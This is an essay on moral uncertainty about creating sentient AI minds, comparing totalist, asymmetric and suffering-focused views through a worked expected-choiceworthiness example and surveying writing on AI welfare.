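# Moral uncertainty about creating AI minds: weighing views that count only suffering against views that also count happiness

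## What the rival views say about creating an AI mind

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, since a person can know everything that would follow from an action and still not know whether to take it. Moral uncertainty matters a good deal in deciding whether to create artificial minds. A developer, or a society that regulates developers, may become able to build AI systems that are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. Some of these minds might be happy and others might suffer. On some moral views, the happiness of a possible mind is a reason to create it, while on others only its suffering counts, as a reason not to create it.

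Someone who gives some probability to views of both kinds needs a rule for combining them. Philosophers have proposed several, from averaging over the views to letting imaginary delegates bargain over the decision, and these rules can lead to different decisions. One worry about averaging is that a view on which a great deal is at stake can determine the decision even when the person thinks the view is unlikely to be true. Views that put extra weight on suffering may well have this influence. Whether they do, and whether that would be a fault in the rule, depends on what each view counts.

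Most questions about animal welfare concern animals that already exist, but people can still decide not to make the AI systems whose welfare is in doubt, as McClelland (2026) points out in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. The number of AI minds could also be enormous. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, observe that advanced systems would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so whoever builds one could profit by making many copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds may do more than outnumber human beings. Some might even be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters, beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it.

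People might also create AI minds without first deciding whether they should. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a report on expert forecasts, includes a scenario in which people unreflectively create a million digital minds within five years of the first one, then notice what they are doing and stop.

### Facts and morals

Much of a developer's uncertainty would be factual, including whether the system is conscious at all. McClelland describes an ongoing disagreement between people who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, and so doubt that a computer could have it, and people who think the right computations would be enough, whatever they run on. People also disagree about how uncertain to be. Some say they can confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others say that nobody can.

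McClelland thinks this question is close to intractable and proposes asking about valence instead: whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. McClelland compares this to the case of sharks, which have monochromatic vision, so we can rule out their experiencing colour without knowing whether they experience anything. Similarly, a system with no valenced states could neither suffer nor be happy, even if it were conscious. Knowing that a system is sentient would still not tell us how much happiness or suffering it would have. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that forecasting the welfare of digital minds requires some sense of what AI cognition will be like and of the scale of the individuals.

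Answering these questions would not settle whether happiness counts in favour of creating a mind. Even if a developer knew for certain that a planned system would spend ten hours in enjoyment for every hour in distress, they might still not know whether the enjoyment is a reason to build it.

Practical proposals can overlook the difference between these views. Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on potentially conscious AI, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza recommend against building systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland calls both proposals the Avoidance Strategy. Avoidance rules out suffering even when we don't know whether a system would be conscious, because a mind that nobody builds cannot suffer, but calling it safe partly depends on assuming that the happiness of possible minds doesn't count. If it does count, refusing to build them forgoes something good,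 and the loss grows with the number of minds. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a third party's digest of Shulman and Bostrom, states that if adding happy people to the world is good, the answer to whether to create digital minds is probably yes.

Bradley and Saad also recommend delay, but for a different reason. They argue that aligning AI systems with human goals could easily involve deceiving, destroying or hurting minds that merit moral consideration, and that this creates a strong presumption against making such minds until people have worked out how to treat them. Because their argument depends on how developers would treat these minds, it leaves mostly open what to think about creating a mind that would have a good life, and the moral views below disagree about that.

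All of these views measure a life only by its happiness and suffering, which is contestable. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that a system with no experiences might still matter morally because it has desires.

### What each view counts, and what it costs

Totalism is the view that an outcome is as good as the happiness in it minus the suffering in it, whoever has them. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call it the Total View and count everyone who ever lives. The reasoning is that if happiness is good, more of it is better, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the happy being would have existed anyway. On this view, creating a happy AI mind adds to the total just as improving a human life does.

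The best-known objection to totalism is that it implies Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, however large, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen compared a civilisation of successful artists and scientists who have deep relationships with a vast crowd who go through life in a stupor and now and then hear a slightly pleasant jingle. Totalism ranks the crowd higher if it is big enough. Such a crowd is less far-fetched for AI minds than for people, because AI minds could be copied cheaply.

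The procreative asymmetry is the view that we have a reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, illustrates its appeal with two cases. If any child a couple could have would suffer all its life with nothing to make up for it, most people think it would be seriously wrong to have the child. If the child would have a good life, most people think the couple are free to have it or not. Broome (2005) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome says he shares the intuition, which he calls the intuition of neutrality, though he has spent many years arguing against it.

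Narveson and Frick each offer a justification for treating happiness and misery so differently. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, so nobody misses out when a happy life does not begin. Frick's more developed answer is that our reasons to give someone well-being are conditional on that person existing. Similarly, a person has reason to keep the promises she makes, but no reason to make promises just so that she can keep them. Frick also describes a weaker asymmetry, between the strict asymmetry and totalism, on which a good life does give some reason to create it, but a much smaller one than a bad life gives against creating it.

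The claim that adding a good life is neutral runs into trouble if "neutral" means "equally good". Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets out Broome's argument. Suppose that one woman exists with a welfare of 5. If adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding a man at 5 makes an equally good world, and so does adding the same man at 6. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, which is very hard to believe, because the second is better for the man and worse for nobody.

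Defenders therefore say that the larger world is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. But suppose the woman is alone at 5 in one world, she is at 5 and the man is at 1 in a second, and both are at 4 in a third. The third world is better than the second because it has more welfare, equally shared. The second is not worse than the first because it only adds a life worth living. So the third is not worse than the first, even though the woman has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, adding the man, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a bad thing. Some defenders accept this and deny that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. This position is awkward, though arguably no more awkward than the Repugnant Conclusion.

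The suffering-only view, also called absolute negative utilitarianism, holds that suffering makes an outcome worse and happiness never makes it better. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to ethical views that focus on suffering, convey the intuition by asking the reader to picture empty space. They see nothing missing there and nothing that needs improvement. They add that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding pleasure, because leaving someone in agony is a grave failure, while leaving a contented person without some further pleasure seems entirely fine.

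The standard objection dates from 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so on the suffering-only view using the weapon seems to improve the world. Mogensen notes that the argument leaves out animals, and that it actually implies it would be desirable to end all beings with welfare. Much of the horror is absent when the decision is whether to create minds, because refraining kills nobody. A case from Thomas Hurka, reported by Knutsson and Vinding, is more telling here. Someone can create either a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one of them has a brief toothache, or nothing at all. The suffering-only view favours creating nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. The essay *against negative utilitarianism* raises the same objection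 using a pinprick and an unimaginably large quantity of happiness, and treats the bare view as hardly worth discussing because so few people hold it. Mogensen also says that not many contemporary philosophers take the view seriously, but he finds something compelling in its central idea that suffering demands a response which a mere lack of pleasure does not.

Suffering-weighted views keep that idea but drop the extreme conclusion. They count happiness but give suffering a finite multiple of its weight, so the value of an outcome is its happiness minus, say, three times its suffering. Knutsson and Vinding class such views as "weak negative" forms of utilitarianism. These views can handle Hurka's toothache, because billions of ecstatic lives outweigh it at any sensible multiple. However, there is no obvious number to choose for the multiple, and with any finite multiple, enough small pleasures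 spread over enough minds can still make up for torture. Many people who worry about suffering find that consequence intolerable.

On lexical views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Southan's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, describes a version about whole lives, on which there is a level of lifetime suffering that no amount of well-being can counterbalance. To support the intuition behind lexical views, Knutsson and Vinding ask the reader to consider someone in unbearable torment who does not consent to it and who judges that nothing could make up for it. They do not see how adding good things elsewhere could make that outcome acceptable. One objection to lexical views imagines a long series of pains, each only slightly worse than the one before. At some step the series must pass from pain that happiness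 can outweigh to pain that it cannot, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference could matter so much. More formal arguments for lexical views start from principles that look harmless.

### Why not just pick one?

Switching to another view to avoid one of these problems does not work well, as impossibility theorems in population ethics show. Population ethics studies choices that affect who will exist, and each theorem proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of principles that all look plausible. Greaves and Ord cite theorems by Parfit, Yew-Kwang Ng, Gustaf Arrhenius and others, and conclude that one can escape the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting something else that is hard to accept, such as rankings that run in a circle, or a preference for adding miserable people over adding happy ones. They think any honest enquirer has to be uncertain. Knutsson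 objects to the way philosophers usually present these results, because many of the supposed paradoxes depend on intuitions and assumptions that not everyone shares. That is a fair point, but it does not obviously help someone who wants to be sure of one view. If informed people disagree even about which conclusions are repugnant, that looks like a further reason to divide one's credence among several views.

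### Four options

A numerical example shows where the views diverge. Suppose the developer knows all the relevant facts, including that every mind would be sentient and that nobody else would gain or lose, so only the moral question remains. The developer has four options.

- NONE creates nobody.
- UNSCREENED creates 1,000 minds. Of these, 900 fare well, with 10 units of happiness and 2 units of suffering each, and 100 fare badly, with 2 units of happiness and 20 units of suffering each.
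- SCREENED creates only the 900 that fare well.
- CAREFUL creates 500 minds, with 10 units of happiness and 0.4 units of suffering each.

The table gives the value of each option on three of the views. We stipulated the units and calculated the values from them.

| View | NONE | UNSCREENED | SCREENED | CAREFUL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totalism | 0 | 5,400 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Suffering-only view | 0 | −3,800 | −1,800 | −200 |
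| Procreative asymmetry | 0 | −1,800 | 0 | 0 |

On totalism, a mind that fares well adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the total, and one that fares badly adds 2 − 20 = −18. UNSCREENED has 900 good lives and 100 bad ones, so its total is 7,200 − 1,800 = 5,400. Leaving out the 100 bad lives raises the total to 7,200. CAREFUL has the best lives, at 9.6 each, but only 500 of them, so its total is 4,800.

The suffering-only row shows total suffering, without subtracting happiness. UNSCREENED contains 1,800 units of suffering in the good lives and 2,000 in the bad ones.

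The last two rows differ because of the suffering inside good lives. Each of the 900 minds in SCREENED suffers a little, 2 units against 10 of happiness. On the suffering-only view those 2 units count against creating the mind, and nothing else about its life counts for anything, so SCREENED comes out at −1,800. On the procreative asymmetry one first asks whether the life as a whole is worth living. At 8 units to the good it is, and a life worth living gives no reason either way. Happiness does some work on the asymmetry, then, since it can compensate for suffering within a single life. It just never adds up to a reason for creating that life. (The asymmetry also gives −1,800 for UNSCREENED, but this is a coincidence of the numbers: it comes from 100 bad lives at −18 each.)

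The three views disagree widely about SCREENED. It is the best option on totalism, worse than creating nobody (NONE) on the suffering-only view, and tied with NONE and CAREFUL on the asymmetry. UNSCREENED is worse than SCREENED on all three views, so anyone whose credence is divided among them can rule it out, provided the screening is actually available.

The asymmetry row uses the simplest version of that view, which adds up how far bad lives fall below zero and counts every other life as zero. Broome's argument counts against this version, because SCREENED would still score 0 if the same 900 minds each had 11 units of happiness instead of 10. More sophisticated versions avoid this problem, some by not assigning values to outcomes at all.

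A suffering-weighted view has no single row because its verdict depends on the multiple. At a multiple of 3, NONE scores 0, UNSCREENED −2,200, SCREENED 3,600 and CAREFUL 4,400, so CAREFUL is now the best option and UNSCREENED is worse than NONE. CAREFUL overtakes SCREENED once the multiple passes 2.5. SCREENED falls below NONE at multiples above 5, and CAREFUL does so only above 25 (own arithmetic again). So a view can give suffering many times the weight of happiness and still favour creating minds, if those minds have lives like the ones in CAREFUL.

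A lexical view's ranking of the options depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose a view is like totalism except that lifetime suffering beyond a certain level cannot be outweighed. If that level is above 20 units, nothing in the example reaches it and the ranking matches totalism's. If it is between 2 and 20, UNSCREENED becomes the worst option however happy the 900 are, and SCREENED stays the best. If it is between 0.4 and 2, SCREENED is unacceptable too, and CAREFUL comes first.

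Nobody knows how to measure an AI system's happiness or suffering in units like these, or even how much of either a human can experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* mentions the lack of clear judgements about the outer limits of human happiness and suffering. The example also assumes that a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering are the same size in some sense that totalists and their opponents could both accept, so that they disagree only about how much each one matters. And it puts all three rows on one scale. The figures within a row show how one view compares the four options. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (choosing the option with the highest average value across the views, weighted by credence) requires the further, contested claim that a loss of 1,800 on the suffering-only view matters exactly a quarter as much as a gain of 7,200 on totalism.

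## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a moral view, and credence is the probability a person gives to that view being correct. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means multiplying an option's choiceworthiness on each view by one's credence in that view, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli have all defended versions of this rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make MEC their default when each view implies how much better one option is than another and these amounts are comparable across views. The calculations below assume this comparability, which is contested.

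### Why treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts?

Suppose a driver is approaching a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road beyond it, and speeding would get her to work slightly earlier. She should still slow down, because a small chance of severely injuring someone matters more than a large chance of being a little late. MacAskill and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to moral risks. If an option avoids a minor wrong on one view but is a grave wrong on another, it seems reckless to choose it just because the first view is 51% likely and the second 49%.

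Their main argument is that we don't normally change our decision rule to suit the subject matter. Someone unsure about biology and someone unsure about geography should both weigh probabilities against stakes, and it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality. We can assign probabilities to moral theories even though a true one is necessarily true, because mathematical truths are necessary too and we can still bet on them sensibly. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π, for example, should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

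People may also be unable to tell which sort of uncertainty they have. In another of the book's cases, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat chickens if they are persons, but she doesn't know whether they are. Her doubt might be about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense. If these doubts called for different decision rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, and that seems bizarre. Many people who doubt that an AI system could matter morally probably can't tell which kind of doubt they have either.

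Considering stakes can also favour an option that no view ranks first. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will have 50 units of welfare and Charlotte none. If Charlotte gets it, she will have 100 and Anne none. If Susan splits the drug, each will have 49. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare. Giving everything to either patient has an average score of 50 across the two views, while splitting the drug scores 73.5 (own arithmetic). Splitting is slightly worse than the best option on each view, but it avoids a large mistake whichever view is true.

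This case is persuasive, but it supports hedging in general more than averaging in particular. MacAskill and colleagues recognise this and base the case for averaging on the analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximizing an average is the standard theory. They add that if some risk aversion turned out to be right when we are uncertain about facts, we should treat moral uncertainty the same way.

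Some critics complain that MEC demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Even people who reject his argument should have some credence in its conclusion, so MEC might require them to give away much of their income. MacAskill and colleagues reply that these critics count demandingness twice. If Singer's conclusion is implausibly demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, which already reduces its weight in the average. They also deny that even a tiny credence would be enough to require giving. On their rough estimate, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, while someone with less than 1% might reasonably keep the money.

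Someone who finds the suffering-only view absurd should give it a low credence. Using its absurdity as a reason to reject MEC as well would count the absurdity twice. MEC might still be flawed if it gave the view more influence than that low credence warrants, so we need to know how much influence it gives.

### Happiness at a discount

Suppose someone has credence p in totalism and 1 − p in the suffering-only view, and is considering an option that would produce total happiness H and total suffering S. Assume that the two views agree on how bad a unit of suffering is and disagree only about whether happiness counts. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this way of comparing views the "common ground" approach.) The option is worth H − S on totalism and −S on the suffering-only view, so its expected choiceworthiness is

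p(H − S) + (1 − p)(−S) = pH − S.

Creating nobody (NONE) scores 0, so creating the minds is better only if pH is greater than S, or equivalently if H/S is greater than 1/p. This derivation and the figures for the four options below are this report's own arithmetic.

Both views count suffering in full, so it gets full weight however the person divides their credence between them. Happiness counts only if totalism is true, so its weight is p, the person's credence in totalism. A convinced totalist would do the same calculation if the suffering were certain and the happiness had only probability p of occurring.

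Dividing pH − S by p gives H − S/p, which is the option's value on a suffering-weighted view with a multiple of 1/p. So someone split evenly between totalism and the suffering-only view should act as if they were certain that suffering matters twice as much as happiness, even if they have no credence in any view that weights suffering this way.

A similar discount appears in work on humanity's long-term future. Rozendal's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (2019), describes views by the ratio of how good it is to create a life with positive welfare to how bad it is to create one equally far below zero. Totalism has a ratio of 1, and views that give no value to creating happy lives have a ratio of 0. Rozendal sets the views with a ratio of 0 aside, partly because they always favour extinction and so make uninteresting rivals to totalism. They become more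 interesting when we average across views, because someone with credence p in totalism and the rest in a view with a ratio of 0 should then act as if the ratio were p.

MacAskill and colleagues give a qualitative version of the argument in chapter 8 of their book. Relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness on some plausible views, and the two matter equally on others, such as classical utilitarianism. They claim that there is no reasonable view on which relieving suffering matters less, so a morally uncertain person should favour relieving suffering more often than a utilitarian would. In his 2019 article *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill suggested that nobody had drawn this implication before.

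I think this argument gets the direction right but leaves the size of the effect open. At 90% credence in totalism, the required ratio of happiness to suffering is about 1.1, which would rarely change a decision, but at 10% credence it is 10. The argument also assumes that there is no credible view on which happiness matters more than suffering. Anyone who gave such a view some credence would have to include it in the average, and it would offset part of the discount.

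### Applying the rule to the four options

UNSCREENED has 9,200 units of happiness and 3,800 of suffering, a ratio of about 2.4. SCREENED has 9,000 and 1,800, a ratio of 5, and CAREFUL has 5,000 and 200, a ratio of 25. The table gives 1/p and each option's expected choiceworthiness at three levels of credence in totalism. NONE scores 0 at all three levels.

| Credence in totalism (p) | Happiness needed per unit of suffering (1/p) | UNSCREENED | SCREENED | CAREFUL |
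| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 4,480 | 6,300 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 800 | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −2,880 | −900 | 300 |

NONE is best when p is below 0.04, CAREFUL is best between 0.04 and 0.4, and SCREENED is best above 0.4. SCREENED overtakes CAREFUL at 0.4 because it adds 4,000 units of happiness and 1,600 of suffering, and 4,000p exceeds 1,600 only when p is above 0.4. UNSCREENED is never best, because SCREENED beats it on both views, but it beats NONE when p is above about 0.41.

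CAREFUL is analogous to splitting the drug in Susan's case. It ranks second on the suffering-only view and third on totalism, but it has the highest expected choiceworthiness over a wide range of credences.

In this example, totalism can prevail with surprisingly little credence because its stakes are higher. According to MEC, someone who is 90% confident in the suffering-only view should still create 500 minds. The suffering-only view counts against CAREFUL by only 200 units, while totalism counts in its favour by 4,800.

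The suffering-only view can also prevail with a minority of the credence if more of the minds fare badly. Suppose UNSCREENED contained 200 badly-off minds instead of 100, along with the same 900 that fare well. It would still rank above NONE under totalism, by 3,600 units, but its ratio of happiness to suffering would fall to about 1.6. UNSCREENED would then have higher expected choiceworthiness than NONE only if p were above about 0.62, so someone with 60% credence in totalism should refrain. The suffering-only view can block creation with less than half the credence only when H/S is between 1 and 2. Below 1, creation is worse than NONE under totalism as well.

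Making every option a million times larger would not change these thresholds, because H and S would grow by the same factor. But Greaves and Ord show that the number of minds matters when totalism is weighed against certain other views.

Risk aversion would raise the thresholds. MacAskill and colleagues mention Lara Buchak's theory, under which a cautious person may give better results less weight than their probability. A simple version squares the probability of the better result before averaging. All three ways of creating minds score better if totalism is true, so their expected score becomes p²H − S. CAREFUL would then be best between p = 0.2 and about p = 0.63, with NONE best below that range and SCREENED above it. A cautious person who thought totalism slightly more likely than not would therefore choose CAREFUL, while standard MEC recommends SCREENED.

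### The probability that the minds are sentient

So far we have assumed that the minds would definitely be sentient. Suppose instead that they would be sentient with probability q. If they are not sentient, there is no happiness or suffering and the score is 0, so the expected choiceworthiness is q(pH − S). Multiplying by q can make a positive score smaller but can't make it negative, so doubts about sentience alone are no reason to prefer NONE. They also don't change the order of the other options if q is the same for all of them.

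The probability q does matter when the choice has other good or bad effects. SCREENED scores 2,700 at p = 0.5. If building the minds would use resources that could otherwise prevent 500 units of human suffering, which both views count in full, building them is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.19. At p = 0.1, SCREENED scores −900. If the finished systems would do work that prevents 200 units of human suffering, someone with this p should build them only if q is below about 0.22. Commercial developers will usually expect some benefit from a system whether or not it is sentient, so the second case is probably closer to the decisions they face.

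A system might also be capable of suffering but not of happiness, or the reverse. If someone thought a system was twice as likely to be capable of suffering as of happiness, the ratio of happiness to suffering required of the design would double, from 1/p to 2/p.

### Views that are neutral about happy lives

The calculation changes if the procreative asymmetry replaces the suffering-only view, because the asymmetry gives SCREENED, CAREFUL and NONE a score of 0 each. With credence p in totalism and the rest in the asymmetry, the expected choiceworthiness of SCREENED is 7,200p, that of CAREFUL is 4,800p and that of NONE is 0. SCREENED is the best option whenever p is above zero. At p = 0.01 the scores are 72, 48 and 0, so someone who is 99% confident that the happiness of a life is no reason to create it should still create 900 happy lives. When the other 99% was in the suffering-only view,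 the best option was NONE.

MacAskill and colleagues make the general point in their discussion of population ethics. They define person-affecting views as holding that bringing a new person into existence is morally neutral. If someone has credence in such a view and also in a view on which a new life would be good, the second view gives a reason to create the life and the person-affecting view gives "no offsetting reason". The person-affecting view therefore does not affect whether creating the life has the higher expected choiceworthiness. The same is true of a bad life, which other views count against. The procreative asymmetry, by contrast, counts against creating bad lives, so it still affects the score of UNSCREENED, which is 7,200p − 1,800 and beats NONE only when p is above 0.25.

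De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) made a similar argument earlier, in *The Point of View of the Universe*. They suggest that even someone who doubts that possible future lives matter should allow for being wrong, and give such a life perhaps 10% of the value of a similar existing one. Because so many people could live in the future, they think this is often enough to make reducing the risk of human extinction highly cost-effective. Giving weight to a view that is neutral about every new life discounts happy and miserable lives alike, so it never changes whether creating a given population is good or bad overall. Giving weight to the suffering-only view discounts happiness alone, so it can make creating a population bad overall when it would otherwise be good.

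When someone has credence in all three views, MEC's ranking of NONE, SCREENED and CAREFUL depends only on the ratio between their credences in totalism and the suffering-only view, and the asymmetry has no effect. Suppose a person has 90% credence in the asymmetry, 6% in totalism and 4% in the suffering-only view. MEC recommends SCREENED. If they instead had 3% credence in totalism and 7% in the suffering-only view, it would recommend CAREFUL. So a small shift in credence between two views that this person thinks are very probably false would change how many minds MEC recommends creating and what those minds' lives would be like.

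A defender of the asymmetry could object to counting it as a zero in the average. Many defenders say that a world with an extra happy life is neither better nor worse than the same world without it, nor exactly as good. Such a view doesn't place every option on a single scale, so there may be no number to average. Chapter 8 of *Moral Uncertainty* explicitly assumes that every view ranks all the options and specifies how much better one is than another. Its conclusion about neutral views is much less secure for versions of the asymmetry that do neither.

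The result also depends on the screening being perfect. Suppose ten of the badly-off minds got through. Each counts for −18 on both totalism and the asymmetry, so SCREENED would score 7,200p − 180. If CAREFUL were still reliable, it would now be the best option until p reached 0.075. Real developers would face some risk of this kind, and the simple form of the asymmetry counts no happiness that could offset it. Rozendal points out that on a view with a ratio of 0, creating a life always has negative expected value, since there is always some chance that the life will be bad. Many people who accept the asymmetry would not want to accept this conclusion, because they think it is fine to have a child who will very probably be happy. The philosopher Teruji Thomas explains why the asymmetry is difficult to reconcile with expected value theory, so its row of numbers is at best a simplification.

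### Why refraining is not automatically safe

On critical-level views, adding a life is good only if its welfare is above some positive level, and bad if it is below that level. These views therefore oppose creating some moderately happy minds, but they don't go as far as the suffering-only view. MacAskill and colleagues show that someone who divides their credence between totalism and critical-level views should act as if there were a single critical level between zero and the levels those views propose. For example, equal credence in totalism and in a critical level of 6 gives an expected level of 3. The lives in SCREENED have a welfare of 8 and those in CAREFUL 9.6, so both options would still beat NONE, and SCREENED would come first.

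The book applies this to eating meat. Some philosophers had argued that a morally uncertain person should be vegetarian because no view forbids avoiding meat, so all the moral risk lies in eating it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that buying meat encourages farmers to raise more animals, some of which, perhaps including cows and sheep, may have moderately happy lives. If the total view is right, it may be wrong not to buy their meat. They conclude only that the verdict depends on how much credence we have in each view, not that we should eat beef.

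NONE is like vegetarianism in this argument, because on totalism it gives up the 7,200 units that SCREENED would add. MacAskill and colleagues think the case for abstaining is much stronger for factory-farmed chickens, because almost everyone agrees that it is bad to bring net unhappy lives into existence. The 100 badly-off minds in UNSCREENED are the equivalent for AI, since all three views count against creating them.

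## The case that extra weight on suffering is fair

This kind of agreement is also the best explanation defenders of MEC have for why suffering gets more weight than happiness. Someone undecided between totalism and the suffering-only view can be sure that the suffering counts without being sure that the happiness does, and it would be odd if that difference didn't affect their choice.

The extra weight on suffering also grows gradually with credence in the suffering-only view. MEC weights happiness by credence in totalism, so a small credence in the suffering-only view lowers that weight only slightly, and there is no level of credence at which it suddenly drops.

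MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several other disputes. Egoism is the view that people have reasons only to improve their own welfare. Other views add reasons to help others, and no plausible view adds reasons to harm them. So someone unsure about egoism should help other people, but give their welfare a little less weight than a convinced altruist would. One's own welfare corresponds to suffering, which every view counts, and other people's welfare corresponds to happiness, which only some views count. The book makes parallel arguments for giving some priority to the badly off and to one's family and friends. Anyone who objects to the extra weight on suffering must also reject these conclusions or explain why happiness is different.

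Some people may think that suspecting egoism is true is no reason at all to do less for others. That is an objection to averaging over moral views in general, and it doesn't show that averaging treats happiness worse than anything else.

### How suffering-focused authors use uncertainty

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Its defenders make less use of moral uncertainty than one might expect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), an essay by Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, mentions it once, in the opening paragraph, where they suggest "being morally uncertain between plausible theories" and taking cooperation between moral views into account. They don't argue that uncertainty itself favours suffering. Instead they present four intuitions, each of which they think "can ground concern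 for suffering as a moral priority" for readers who don't share the others:

- Making existing beings happy matters more than creating happy beings.
- No amount of happiness can counterbalance torture-level suffering.
- Happiness consists in the absence of suffering.
- Values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns.

Under moral uncertainty, having several reasons to prioritize suffering strengthens the case for doing so. A person who gave each of the four intuitions a 15% chance of being right, and treated them as independent, would think it about 48% likely that at least one was right (own arithmetic). Gloor and Mannino say that the intuitions sometimes overlap, so the figure would probably be lower.

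But that 48% is not a credence in the suffering-only view, because the intuitions have different implications for creating minds. If happiness is just the absence of suffering, a happy AI mind adds nothing of value, as on the suffering-only view. The intuition about creating happy beings leads to something like the procreative asymmetry, which doesn't affect MEC's choice between SCREENED and NONE. The intuition about torture matters only for designs that risk extreme suffering. And if happiness has diminishing returns, the first happy minds might be worth almost as much as totalists think, and later ones less.

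One of the essay's thought experiments comes close to the developer's position. Suppose you are on a beach and decide that a swim is worth the pain of walking barefoot over hot sand. Then suppose you control a supercomputer that can produce conscious experiences. You could use 10% of it for painful hot-sand moments and 90% for happy swimming moments, with no memory or anticipation connecting the two. Gloor and Mannino find it much less obvious that this trade is worth making. The thought experiment counts most strongly against UNSCREENED, where 100 minds have 20 units of suffering each and only 2 of happiness. In SCREENED, every mind that suffers also gets five times as much happiness. The thought experiment counts against SCREENED only if we treat the moments of a life as belonging to separate individuals, which the essay sometimes does.

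Another of their cases supports MacAskill and colleagues' claim that no reasonable view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple. In ten minutes it will collapse and kill them. You can't save them, but you can release a gas that would make them euphoric until then. Doing so seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible. The contrast is striking, but it is weaker evidence about creating minds, because a totalist could say that contentment is already very good and that the gas adds little to it. On that view, creating a contented mind would still add plenty of value.

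Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, appeals to agreement more directly. He writes that his title term "highlights a crucial point of agreement among a wide range of ethical views", and he hopes it will unite a coalition around reducing suffering in practice. Readers can join without accepting all of his arguments. However, this agreement is among people who already give suffering special priority, and totalists don't. Vinding asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999% of a population of 10³² could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the other 10²⁴. Totalists will generally answer yes. MEC still puts extra weight on suffering, because it requires only that totalists think suffering is bad.

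### Uncertainty about AI systems

Several writers on AI argue for caution under uncertainty, and most of what they say would stand even if happiness and suffering mattered equally.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. He argues that we don't understand consciousness or technological progress well enough to say that sentient AI is particularly unlikely, and that "the fact that a risk is uncertain is no reason to discount it". The harm could also be vast, since trillions of copies might suffer. He recommends weighting a system's interests by the probability that it is sentient, so that the suffering of a system with a 50% chance of sentience counts half as much as that of a being known to be sentient. A varied group of experts would set the probability by deliberating together and stating their reasons.

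None of this relies on the procreative asymmetry. Dung wants an approach that does well by utilitarian standards and, as far as possible, preserves the chance of very good outcomes. Applying his discount to happiness as well as suffering would leave the balance between them unchanged. His argument gives more weight to suffering because he compares AI suffering only with benefits to human beings and leaves out any happiness the AI systems might have. A totalist could adopt his method and add that happiness to the calculation. Dung does give a practical reason to expect suffering, which is that people may fail to recognise it and treat these minds with complete disregard.

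Bradley and Saad rely even less on an asymmetry between happiness and suffering. They imagine Emma, an emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company confines her, deceives her, modifies her goals and limits her abilities. Paying her would not make this acceptable, because she has had no adequate chance to look for other work and it is doubtful that she gave informed consent. Bradley and Saad think the case against such treatment holds even if there is considerable doubt about her moral status. Even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like ours would require the company to justify how it treats her. They point out that we wouldn't let an airline or a drinks manufacturer expose its customers to anything like that much risk.

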